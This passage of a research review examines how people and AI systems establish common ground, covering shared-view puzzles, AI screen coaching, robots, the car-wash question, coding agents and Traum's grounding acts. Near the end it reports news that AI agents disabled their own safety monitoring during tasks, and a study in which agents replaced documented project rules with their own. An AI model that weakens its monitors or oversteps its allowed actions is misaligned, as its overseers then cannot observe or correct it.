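| 2013, second experiment, same pairs | Same orientation as the Worker's view / flipped and turned | 37 / 86 |

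An immediate view saved the pairs about a third of their time, but a three-second delay removed most of that benefit. In a separate study, Gergle and colleagues varied the delay and found that communication began to break down once it exceeded 950 milliseconds. The view helped most when the blocks were hard to describe. Without it, pairs took much longer with tartan blocks than with plain red or yellow ones. With an immediate view, this difference almost disappeared because the Helper could see which block the Worker picked up and correct a wrong choice.

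A shared view can help in two ways. It shows the Helper how far the work has got, knowledge that psychologists call situation awareness, and whether the Worker understood the last instruction. The flipped and turned views separated these two effects. The software changed the Helper's copy of the target in the same way as the view of the work, so the Helper could still tell whether a block was in the right place, but "to the left of it" no longer meant the same to both people. Pairs used fewer such phrases and took more than twice as long, although they did not need more words to discuss how far they had got. The continuous view also helped far more when the views were mismatched than when they matched. Workers who could send only snapshots sent about twelve with mismatched views and about five with matching ones.

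The 2004 experiment also tested mutual awareness. The Worker's own screen was the same in every condition, and the experimenters told both people beforehand what the Helper could see. Workers used more words when the Helper could not see the puzzle, and said more often that they had understood. When the Helper could see it, they let their moves show that they had understood, or asked "Like that?" The Workers' behaviour therefore depended on what they knew about the Helper's view.

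With the delayed view, pairs stated their understanding hardly more often than with the immediate view, yet they were almost as slow as pairs with no view. They seem to have relied on the picture even though it was out of date.

### The same kind of puzzle with GPT-4.1

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, adapted the puzzle for a person and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that accepts text and images. They recruited 40 people in the UK. Half worked with a shared view and half without. In each half, ten people were Helpers and ten were Workers, and GPT-4.1 took the other role. Partners communicated by text chat. After a practice puzzle, each pair had up to five minutes for each of four more. The Worker chose from 24 patterned pieces, many of them similar. All four solutions used the same pieces in different arrangements,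 so a pair could reuse the descriptions they had agreed on.

In this study, the Helper saw the work in snapshots, which the system sent only when the Worker wrote that a move was done. Gergle and colleagues' second 2013 experiment had a similar snapshot condition, in which human pairs were much slower than with a continuous view. This study did not test how people and GPT-4.1 would do with a continuous view.

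Even so, pairs who shared a view through the snapshots matched the target exactly more often than pairs without one (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition, and the two conditions did not differ significantly in the number of words the partners used.

This last result is surprising because human pairs usually talk more to make up for a missing view. When the person was the Helper and GPT-4.1 the Worker, both asked for or made fewer clarifications and repairs without the view. Poelitz and colleagues attribute part of this to how GPT-4.1 responded. In one exchange, a participant who had placed a piece asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the progress and moved on to the next piece without asking her what the board looked like. People in the Worker role mostly typed "done" or "ok", whether or not the model could see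 the result. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking questions because the model did nothing useful with them.

The two roles also differed in how efficient the partners became. With a shared view, human Helpers used fewer words as the puzzles went on. GPT-4.1 as Helper did not, and kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" even once a shorter phrase would have done. Without the shared view, its messages became shorter, apparently because it checked less. It also repeated errors that people had corrected. One participant told it to turn a striped piece 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

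Each partner also had information the other lacked. GPT-4.1 moved pieces by calling commands that required each piece's number, such as ID 18, which the person couldn't see until the model mentioned it. Some human Helpers then adopted these numbers and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers identified pieces unambiguously for the program but didn't describe what they looked like, so these Helpers had to remember which piece each number stood for or ask the model for a list.

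The comparison with human pairs is indirect, because no two people did this version of the task together and Gergle and colleagues' pairs spoke aloud. Clark and Brennan noted that people are willing to use more words when talking than when typing, so typing may explain some of the missing clarification. The study also had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a moderate difference in word count. There is stronger evidence that the shared view helped the pairs get the work right, though Poelitz and colleagues themselves doubt whether mutual belief is a sensible aim for a person and a language model.

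### Coaching someone over a shared screen

Computer coaching is a more realistic test, because the screen changes constantly and the learner often doesn't know the names of things. In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded 72 sessions in which experts taught novices to use Excel, the design programs Figma, Blender and Onshape, or the music program FL Studio. The learners shared their screens over Zoom, and the coaches could talk, draw on the screen or take control of it. About 27 percent of the coaches' remarks coincided with a drawing. Such a drawing shows the learner which button the coach means and that the coach is looking at the same part of the screen.

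Chen and colleagues then gave ten other learners an AI coach for 36 sessions. The coach ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, which received one picture of the screen per second and worked from the last ten seconds of pictures and conversation. The researchers didn't let it draw on the screen because earlier research had found models poor at giving exact positions.

Learners with a human coach finished the task in all 72 sessions, but those with the AI coach finished it in only 9 of 36. The learners also did a similar task on their own before and after each session. Their average progress on it rose from 33 to 88 percent with a human coach, and from 13 to 45 percent with the AI coach. The groups had different people in them, and the AI coach's learners started from a lower level, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the coach. The human coaches could also draw and take control,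 which gave them a further advantage.

The conversations show more directly what went wrong. Chen and colleagues counted 294 breakdowns in 3,241 turns:

- In 122 cases the model misread the current state of the screen.
- In 93 it repeated an instruction instead of finding out what the problem was.
- In 79 it didn't give learners enough help to find the right control.

The learners had shared their screens with the model but still had to describe what was on them. The model told one learner to click a button that did not exist, and kept repeating the instruction. Another learner had to say "I'm done" before the model would move on. A human coach could have seen that the learner was finished, just as the Helper in the puzzle could see a correctly placed block.

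In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used recordings of the human sessions and asked six models to produce the coach's next remark. They told each model in advance what kind of remark to make, such as an explanation or a correction. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how similar each answer was to the coach's actual remark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.4 out of 100 with the conversation and the pictures, 41.9 with the conversation alone and 30.0 with the pictures alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.3 with both and 35.9 with the conversation alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on text and make little use of the pictures.

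That conclusion is plausible, but the recordings may exaggerate it. The human coach and learner had already described much of what was on the screen, so the images had less to add. Human experts also rated individual remarks by Gemini 3.1 Pro about as relevant and correct as those of the human coaches. In a live session, the model has no human coach's earlier remarks to work from. If it misreads the screen, its next remark is wrong too, and the learner may not know enough to notice. The live sessions used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, so we can't tell from them how often Gemini 3.1 Pro would make the same mistakes.

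### Timing, interruption and brief acknowledgments

When people work together, the timing of what they say can matter as much as the content. Gergle and colleagues describe an experiment by Clark and Krych in which one person told another how to build a LEGO model. Speakers who could see the builder's hands changed their sentences halfway through in response to what the builder did. Pairs with this view spent about 15 percent less time checking that they had understood each other. To do the same, an AI system would need to see the action soon enough and be able to change a sentence it had already begun.

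Silence is also hard to interpret. Clark and Brennan point out that a speaker who takes too long to answer may seem to have left the conversation, while a long pause in mid-turn can sound like the end of the turn. The length of pause that people expect depends on what they are doing. Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, recorded 18 pairs of people playing the puzzle game Portal 2, with each player seeing the game from a separate viewpoint. The median silence between speakers lasted 666 milliseconds, compared with 380 in a collection of ordinary conversations. Tomlin and colleagues think the players were filling these gaps with actions. A voice system that treats any pause of a certain length as the end of a turn would therefore probably interrupt people who are busy with a task.

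Chen and colleagues' AI coach had little control over its timing. It spoke when the learner asked something, and otherwise gave an instruction every 20 seconds. An expert who sees a learner open the wrong menu can say "no, the other one" at once, but this coach might not speak until several steps later. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored higher on the recordings, took much longer to respond. Given how much a three-second delay hindered Gergle and colleagues' human pairs, even a better coach may be less useful if its remarks come late.

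Brief acknowledgments, such as "uh huh", are a further difficulty. They made up half of the learners' utterances in the human coaching sessions, and they signal that the coach can continue but need no reply. A system that treats every sound as a new turn would stop talking at each one, while a system that can't listen while speaking would miss them, and would also miss a learner saying "wait".

Duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, remove that second obstacle. They still have to tell an "uh huh" from a "wait" and respond correctly to each. Chen and colleagues suggest testing such models in future work, so their coach's failures don't show what a duplex model can do.

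### Robots in the same room

A robot comes closer to face-to-face conversation than any chatbot, since it is in the room and can move, look and point. But sharing a space doesn't by itself give a person and a robot common ground. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, She and colleagues (2014) explained that the two perceive the space so differently that their representations of it don't match. If a person asks for "the blue mug" and the robot's software has classified the mug as a bowl, the robot may have a clear image of the mug and still find nothing that fits the request. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2016) adds that people and robots are also mismatched in reasoning and action, and argues that both have to make an extra effort.

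A robot can help establish common ground by saying what it perceives. If it says "I see a blue bowl beside the plate", the person can work out that it has detected the mug but mistaken it for a bowl. A 2022 blog post, *collaborative effort for common grounding in human robot dialogue*, summarises an experiment from the 2014 paper. The experimenters compared robots that made more or less effort to share such information, and measured both whether people thought they had reached common ground and whether they actually had. More effort improved grounding, especially when the robot's and the person's perceptions differed greatly.

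A robot can also learn which of its perceptions to trust. *Learning to Mediate Perceptual Differences in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* describes a robot that learns from talking with a person how reliable each kind of information is, such as an object's type. If the robot often gets the type wrong but usually gets the position right, it can give more weight to "next to the plate" than to "mug". This helps it find the right object, but the person won't know what the robot has learned unless the robot shows it.

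Gaze and pointing can supply some of the missing evidence. In an example from Clark and Brennan, a person asked about the colour of a flower in a photograph points to one and replies, "You mean this one?" The gesture shows which flower she has in mind, and her partner can confirm it with a "yes". A robot that points at the mug before picking it up likewise gives the person a chance to correct it.

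A robot's gaze is less reliable evidence of what it perceives than a person's, because a robot can turn its head towards a mug without recognising it. Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021), in *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, note that people take information from everything about a robot's body, whereas a computer has a screen for conveying information. Like van der Meulen and colleagues, they warn that humanlike behaviour can lead people to expect too much of a robot. They also argue that models of communication should represent the human and the robot differently.

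Partners who face the same table from different sides also have to settle whose left "left" refers to. Gergle and colleagues showed, using flipped and turned views, how much this can slow two people who have the same senses. Tomlin and colleagues' players had the same difficulty because each saw the game from a different position. They often used ambiguous spatial phrases and relied on gaze, actions and requests for clarification to resolve them.

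Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, tested how well language models follow such references in transcripts. Some transcripts came from a game in which two people search for each other in a set of rooms, each seeing only the room they are in. Others came from a task in which two people describe slightly different pictures to find the differences. The researchers wrote 400 questions about these conversations, such as what colour the sofa was in the second house "that I visited". Changing "I" to "you" can change the answer, so a model has to keep track of who saw what.

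Five open models received the full transcripts, and a model graded their answers. On questions that identified something by its position, the best of the five got 56 percent right for the room game and 32 percent for the picture task. People who tried the benchmark got 87.5 percent right overall.

The models did worse still when they had to infer what someone had seen. For example, if one player asks whether the second player's bathroom has a pink towel, the second can infer that the first has been in a bathroom with one. The best scores on these questions were 40 and 20 percent. The models tested were fairly small and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer and larger ones may do much better. The tested models also worked only from text, whereas a robot would have to recognise the towel before it could work out who else had seen it.

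## Needs, purposes and the cost of effort

A partner who knows what someone can see may still not know what that person wants. Suppose a woman gets off a late train in a small town and asks a man on the platform, "Is anything still open?" A launderette is open, so he could truthfully say yes. Instead, he tells her that the pizza place behind the church serves until eleven. He guesses that she wants food because he would want it after an evening on a train. If he is wrong and she needs a pharmacy, she can say so, and they have lost only a few seconds.

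A model has no needs of its own to consult, but it can draw on what people have written about late arrivals, what the woman has told it, and tools that look up her situation. *AURA* (2026) describes a test of such tools, using the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, on 100 questions with an unstated need behind the literal wording. The system's answers scored 0.22 out of 1 for covering that need when it took the questions literally, and 0.73 when it could look things up. Adding a step to infer the person's intent raised the score to 0.80. But the tools could return things like the user's mood or unspoken goal, which few real systems can look up.

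### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, someone told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. Walking makes sense for 50 metres, but the person would arrive without the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the question spread across social media. According to IBM, some people took the answers as proof that AI is not very intelligent, while others blamed the question for being unclear.

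Two people would normally understand the question. Both know that the car has to be there to be washed, so saying it would be wasted effort and might make the listener wonder what the speaker meant. People still sometimes get it wrong. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between two buttons, 71.5 percent correctly chose "drive". Opper also asked each of the 53 models the question ten times. Five answered correctly every time, and 33 never did.

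Some of the explanations were odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose walking. Sonar Pro, a model from the company Perplexity, sometimes chose driving because, it said, walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. A right answer therefore doesn't show that a model has worked out what the trip is for. A model might also say "drive" just because driving seems the safer advice.

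To separate these cases, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one question of each pair an unstated requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. For example, a couch that someone has to move becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. A model's selectivity is p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is how often it chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies and p₂ is how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always recommends the car scores 1 − 1 = 0.

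| | Cautious action when needed | Cautious action when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, nine of the ten models were less selective than the people. The strongest models rarely missed a requirement but often answered as if one applied when it didn't.

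The models still did worst on questions like the original one, where something had to be at the destination. They chose the right action 73 percent of the time on these, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of requirement. When the question was about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose "drive" only 46 percent of the time. These results date from July 2026, and most of the models now have successors, which may do better.

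For seven open models, Li and colleagues could also measure how strongly each one leaned towards walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model worked from the purpose of the trip, distance would not affect its answer about the car wash at all. But every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way on both trips. The need for the car only shifted it by a roughly constant amount:

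preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop + shift

The shift is negative, and a total above zero, measured in log-odds, means "walk". In six of the models the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but for a poor reason, since it had little preference for walking in the first place. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, that preference was only 0.9. Adding an average shift of −2.5 gives −1.6, so its answer was "drive".

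### Knowing a purpose and acting on it

A model may go along with an impossible request even when it knows the fact that makes it impossible, such as that a car wash needs a car. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise hidden among numbers and details, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to plan around it in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent. The researchers picked requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. When asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models often knew it. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but still went along with the request in 44 percent of cases.

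Chlapanis and colleagues had similarly found that models showed knowledge of feelings and senses when a question mentioned them, but did not use it in free associations. The requests extend this pattern to practical advice.

Models may treat a speaker's intentions in the same way. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could infer if someone wanted recognition or criticism, using clues such as whether the occasion was a birthday gift or a portfolio. Simple classifiers that read the intention from the internal activity of six models scored 0.87 to 0.95, while one that used only the words scored 0.65. The models did not always act on the intention, though the evidence for this was weaker when they had to infer it than when the person had stated it.

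Letting a model reason for longer may not help either. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that reasoning can lead models to read "some" and "or" literally, and warns that users may get answers that are technically correct but miss what the users meant.

One remedy is to make the model write down the purpose before it answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a prompt template that did this produced the right answer to the car-wash question in 17 of 20 runs. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as the person's trip in the three failures. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the template worked in all 100 runs when used alone, but in at most 30 percent of runs when placed inside the long instructions of a commercial product.

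Li and colleagues tried three prompts of this general kind on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by a small amount. Some of the others led a model to infer requirements that weren't there. Stating the requirement worked better for the models that tended to miss it, so users have some reason to say things they would leave out with a person.

### How much understanding is enough, and for whom

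How carefully partners check that they understand each other also depends on their purpose, as with the callers who repeat a telephone number digit for digit. In another example from Clark and Brennan, an expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump named a part and waited for an "okay" before saying where it went. If the novice had picked up the wrong piece, the rest of the instruction would have been useless. Partners may also want different amounts of certainty. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game. The son thinks he has understood, but the father has doubts and keeps testing him.

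The difference is larger with a model, because only the person bears the consequences of a misunderstanding. Someone who asks when the last ferry leaves may just be curious, or may be about to drive two hours to catch it. If she is driving and gets the time for the wrong day, she spends the night at the harbour, and nothing happens to the model. A clerk in the ticket office wouldn't be stranded either, but he might feel bad or have to face her the next morning, so he has a reason to ask which day she is travelling.

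The closest thing a model has to a stake is whatever its training rewarded. If the people who rated its answers preferred complete and confident ones, it will tend to answer straight away, however much depends on the answer. Developers can also reward care, so this tendency isn't fixed. This is an argument from how training works, not an experimental result. A user can reduce the problem by mentioning what is at stake, since "I'm driving two hours for this" shows how certain the answer needs to be.

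Misunderstandings can do more harm when a model can act as well as talk. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that an agent can spend a user's money in ways she didn't intend, or overwrite her family photos. They argued that besides stating her goals, she needs a way to check what the agent has understood, so that she can correct mistakes before it does something that can't be undone.

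### Who pays for grounding

Clark and Brennan divide the effort of grounding into eleven costs. Between two people, the speaker bears the costs of formulation and production, the listener bears those of reception and understanding, and both bear the other seven. The last column of the table applies their list to a person typing to a model, based on analysis rather than measurement.

| Cost | What it covers | Who pays when the partner is a model |
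|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning what to say | The person plans her request. The model's planning takes computing time, and she waits for it |
| Production | Speaking, typing or writing | The person types. The model can write a page in seconds |
| Reception | Reading or listening, and waiting for the message | The person reads every line. The model can process a long document in seconds |
| Understanding | Working out unfamiliar words and missing context | The person, who also suffers if the model gets it wrong |
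| Start-up | Getting the other's attention and opening the exchange | The model is always available, but the person may have to explain the background again |
| Delay | Pausing to plan or revise | The person waits for the model. She can take a day to reply without inconveniencing it |
| Asynchrony | Losing precise timing | The person, who can't put in an "okay" or a "no" at the right word |
| Speaker change | Handing over the turn | The person, who has to wait for a long answer to end or stop it |
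| Display | Pointing at things or showing them | The person has to photograph or paste what she means. The model can draw a diagram with little effort |
| Fault | The consequences of mistakes | The person, for her own mistakes and for the model's |
| Repair | Putting mistakes right | The person has to notice the mistake and explain it. The model then redoes the work |

The model's share consists almost entirely of computing. Its provider pays for that and passes some of it on to customers.

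The principle of least collaborative effort works between people partly because each of them has effort to save. A colleague might need half an hour to write a 600-word email that takes three minutes to read, so he has good reason to first consider whether anyone wants it. A model produces the same text in seconds, but the reader still needs three minutes. Since the effort of writing no longer limits the length of the answer, any restraint has to come from training, the provider's computing bill, or a user who asks for something shorter.

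This imbalance can also help the user. She can paste in 200 pages to ask a single question, which she would hardly do to a colleague, or send half a sentence and let the model work out the rest. The principle still gives sensible advice here, because it concerns the partners' combined work. When computing costs little and the reader's time is valuable, a model should work longer to produce a shorter answer. No experiment described here tests whether models do this.

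Some evidence comes from programming. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' code changes with reference solutions to the same problems and found the agents' changes consistently longer, even when the agents succeeded often. A longer change isn't necessarily worse, but a developer who wants to check it has more to read. Agents often write the tests for their code as well, but this doesn't necessarily save the developer any work, because she has to check that the tests reflect what she wanted.

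### Agents on long tasks

An agent may work for hours before anyone looks at the result, so a misunderstanding at the start can affect everything it does. Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods (2005) analysed what people need to carry out an activity jointly. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) summarises Klein's work on people and agents as three requirements: mutual predictability, directability and common ground.

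A developer might ask an agent to add a new payment method to an online shop. Predictability means that she can expect the agent to leave the customer accounts alone, and that the agent can plan on her not rewriting the same files in the meantime. Directability means that she can change the agent's course partway through, and that the agent can change hers by reporting a problem. Common ground covers what both can take as settled, such as which currencies the shop accepts. If she doesn't know what the agent is doing, she can't predict what it will do or redirect it in time.

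Wang and colleagues base their idea of "task alignment" on Clark and Brennan. They define it as the process by which a person and an agent establish and maintain a shared understanding of the task. They propose to measure it as

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

where z_H is the task as the human intends it, z_C is the task as the coding agent interprets it, and "sim" is some measure of how similar the two are. The formula covers less than the definition. Two versions of a task can match without either side having grounds to believe that they do, as with Clark's father and son and their unread notes. A developer in that position would still have to check everything.

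Wang and colleagues also describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts work without inferring unstated constraints. The user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and the next attempt brings a new misunderstanding. They want agents to identify the choices that matter in a task and let the user make them, instead of handing over finished work for her to accept or reject.

Qiao and colleagues watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, on an unfamiliar codebase in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours, then asked them to explain the code they had submitted. For eight of the ten, the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the code. Of the other two, one couldn't explain code that passed most of the tests, and one gave a good explanation of code that passed few. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent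 the least time testing it themselves. With ten participants, these results are only descriptive, but they show that a developer can have a working program and still be poorly placed to direct what the agent does next.

### Instructions as evidence

The measure of task alignment assumes that the user knows what the task requires. The main example in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a user who does not. Payments in an online shop keep timing out, so its owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that most of these payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge those customers twice.

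Anyone who has bought something knows why being charged twice is bad, and a human programmer could infer from this the unstated requirement that each order is charged only once. But he could not have known from shared needs that the payments had gone through. He would have had to check the records, which an agent can also do.

Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out necessary requirements. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project. The researchers then built 64 tasks with five requirements each, all of them discoverable from the project's files or by running its code. The opening instruction never covered more than two of the five. Another model played the user and did not know the rest, so the agent could not learn them by asking. After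 each failed attempt, the simulated user described what had gone wrong in practice.

Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, met all five requirements in 61 to 83 percent of tasks when the instructions listed them. With the incomplete instruction, they met all five in only 3 to 28 percent of tasks on the first attempt. After four attempts, with the user's complaints as feedback, the best model reached 62.5 percent. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than to follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. A separate planning phase did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested with it, mostly because they stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

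The researchers also looked at 100 failed attempts from a wider set of twelve models. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it never fixed a problem that its own check had displayed. In 11, it repaired only the case the user had complained about, and in 10, it built the user's mistaken belief into the program although the records contradicted it. In these cases the agent failed to use available information, much as the models that had the facts about car washes did.

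The tasks are artificial: AI systems built them and people reviewed them. Their instructions also deliberately leave out a great deal, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often real projects go wrong. The comparison with complete instructions is more informative because it shows that the models could do most of the work once someone had spelled out what it had to achieve.

An agent can also go too far when it acts on its interpretation of an instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) says the company had not determined whether they were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. An agent can correctly infer what the finished work has to do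 and still be wrong about what it may do to get there, and a user who hasn't objected to a proposed step hasn't necessarily agreed to it. In the payment case, the agent can read the records and make sure its new code doesn't charge anyone twice. If it finds that earlier customers already paid twice, it should tell the owner, who can decide whether to send refunds.

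## How language models signal and check understanding

The agent has to tell the shop owner what it found so that she can decide about refunds, and then interpret her reply correctly to act on her decision. Both therefore have to keep track of what they have settled. Traum designed his grounding acts so that a program could track this after every utterance. Researchers now count similar acts to compare language models with people.

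### Keeping track of what is settled

In Traum's scheme, partners build common ground in small units, each of which holds some content that one of them has introduced. A unit may be grounded, abandoned, or waiting for one partner to do something. Seven acts can change its state:

- Initiate opens a unit, which then waits for the other partner to acknowledge it.
- Continue adds related content from the same speaker. The unit still waits for an acknowledgment.
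- Acknowledge grounds the unit, if it comes from the partner who owes it.
- Repair changes the content, and the other partner now has to acknowledge the new version.
- Request repair obliges the other partner to correct or confirm the content, after which the one who asked acknowledges the result.
- Request acknowledgment leaves the unit waiting but prompts the other partner to respond.
- Cancel abandons the unit. Its content can return only in a new one.

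This solves the boxcar problem. After the speaker says "move the boxcar to Corning", the unit still needs an acknowledgment. If he adds "and load it with oranges" before the listener responds, he continues that unit. If the listener says "ok" first, the first unit is grounded and he initiates a second. Either way, the program can select its next action without waiting for more of the conversation.

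*Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) labels a short dialogue in which a guide directs a friend to a bakery. The last column below applies Traum's states to the guide's directions.

| Act | Words | State of the unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guide initiates | "head east until you see the bakery near the mall" | Friend has to acknowledge |
| Friend acknowledges | "Okay" | Grounded |
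| Friend requests repair | "Is it the bakery next to the supermarket?" | Guide has to repair |
| Guide repairs | "The one across the road" | Friend has to acknowledge |
| Friend requests acknowledgment | "Next to the mall?" | Guide has to acknowledge |
| Guide acknowledges | "Yes, that's it!" | Grounded |

The friend said "okay" too early, since there were two bakeries and he had the wrong one in mind. Traum allowed for this by treating "grounded" as a current best guess that a later repair can reopen. Replies like the friend's "Next to the mall?" are still hard to interpret. A listener who repeats or rephrases something may be acknowledging it, correcting it or asking whether he heard it correctly, and each of these leaves the unit in a different state.

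The acts describe what partners do but not when an act is worth the trouble. For that, Traum proposed a rough formula for the usefulness U of performing an act α to ground some content μ:

U(α, μ) ≈ GC(μ) × [G(μ, α) − G(μ)] / C(α)

GC(μ) is how important it is for the partners to ground μ. G(μ) is how well they have already grounded it, and G(μ, α) is how well they will have grounded it after the act α. C(α) is the cost of the act, including the risk that the act itself needs repair. An agent about to delete a folder should therefore name the folder first, because a mistake would be serious and the check takes only one line. If the user has just confirmed the folder, asking again would annoy them and add almost nothing to G.

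The amount of grounding people do varies between media, as does the effort it takes. Traum cites spoken problem-solving dialogues in which over 93 percent of substantive turns got a grounding response from the other person. When people solved a mystery by typing in a virtual world with a shared whiteboard, the figure was 41 percent. A fair comparison between models and people therefore has to use the same medium.

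### Counting the acts in people and models

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, made such a comparison. Others had noticed that models skip grounding, but had not measured how often. The researchers counted three acts:

- A clarification asks what the partner meant, to prevent a misunderstanding.
- A follow-up asks for more about something already understood.
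- An acknowledgment, such as "I see", counted only if the message did nothing else.

Putting "OK" in front of a question distinguishes follow-ups from clarifications. "OK, are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up, while "OK, do you mean the head girl?" sounds odd, so it is a clarification.

They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported someone in distress, taught English, or asked for a charitable donation. For each of this person's messages, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and asked it to write the next message in the same role. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

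| Conversation | Follow-up: GPT-3.5 / people | Acknowledgment: GPT-3.5 / people | Clarification: GPT-3.5 / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8 / 27.9 | 1.1 / 12.9 | 0 / 3.1 |
| Teaching | 11.6 / 12.0 | 5.7 / 16.6 | 0.6 / 3.8 |
| Persuasion | 1.7 / 8.2 | 1.8 / 6.1 | 0 / 0.3 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The gap varied, and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

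A model could match these totals and still ask at the wrong moments. The researchers therefore also measured whether acts occurred in the same places, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model and the person agreed on whether to use an act, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance. GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgments and almost 0 for clarifications. Two people reached only about 0.38 on the emotional support conversations, so there is often more than one good moment to ask. When told to ask more, GPT-3.5 asked 50 percent more follow-ups than people did, but its timing improved only a little.

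### What preference training rewards

An older version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 29 percent of the emotional support messages, about as often as people. This led Shaikh and colleagues to suspect that training had made the newer models ask less often. Developers usually train a chat model first on example answers and then on preference data, which consists of pairs of replies with the better one marked.

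The researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on example answers and on preferences, saving ten versions during each stage. Training on example answers had no clear effect on agreement with people. During preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89, although the trained model acknowledged more often than before. The evidence that preference training reduces the overall number of grounding acts comes from a separate set of Llama 7B models that others had trained on human preferences. Depending on the training method, their rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7 or 12 percent, and agreement fell by about 40 percent.

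One likely reason language models answer without first asking for information they need is that raters judge a reply before seeing where it leads. Suppose someone writes that her friends at work are upset because she is leaving for a new job. One reply asks whether she is happy about the move. Another sympathises and gives her four pieces of advice. The question may lead to much better advice, but only after she answers it, and the rater has to choose before then. The rater picks the full answer because it looks more helpful, and training on many such choices makes the model more likely to answer at once.

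The data fit this explanation. In UltraFeedback, the preference collection used for Mistral, 13.8 percent of the preferred examples contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. An AI system supplied those ratings, so impatient human raters can't be the only cause. Shaikh and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by comparing raters who saw one reply with raters who saw the whole conversation. The results support the earlier argument that models answer too readily because their training rewarded it, at least for models of 2023, though developers have changed their methods since.

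### Who repairs conversations with chatbots

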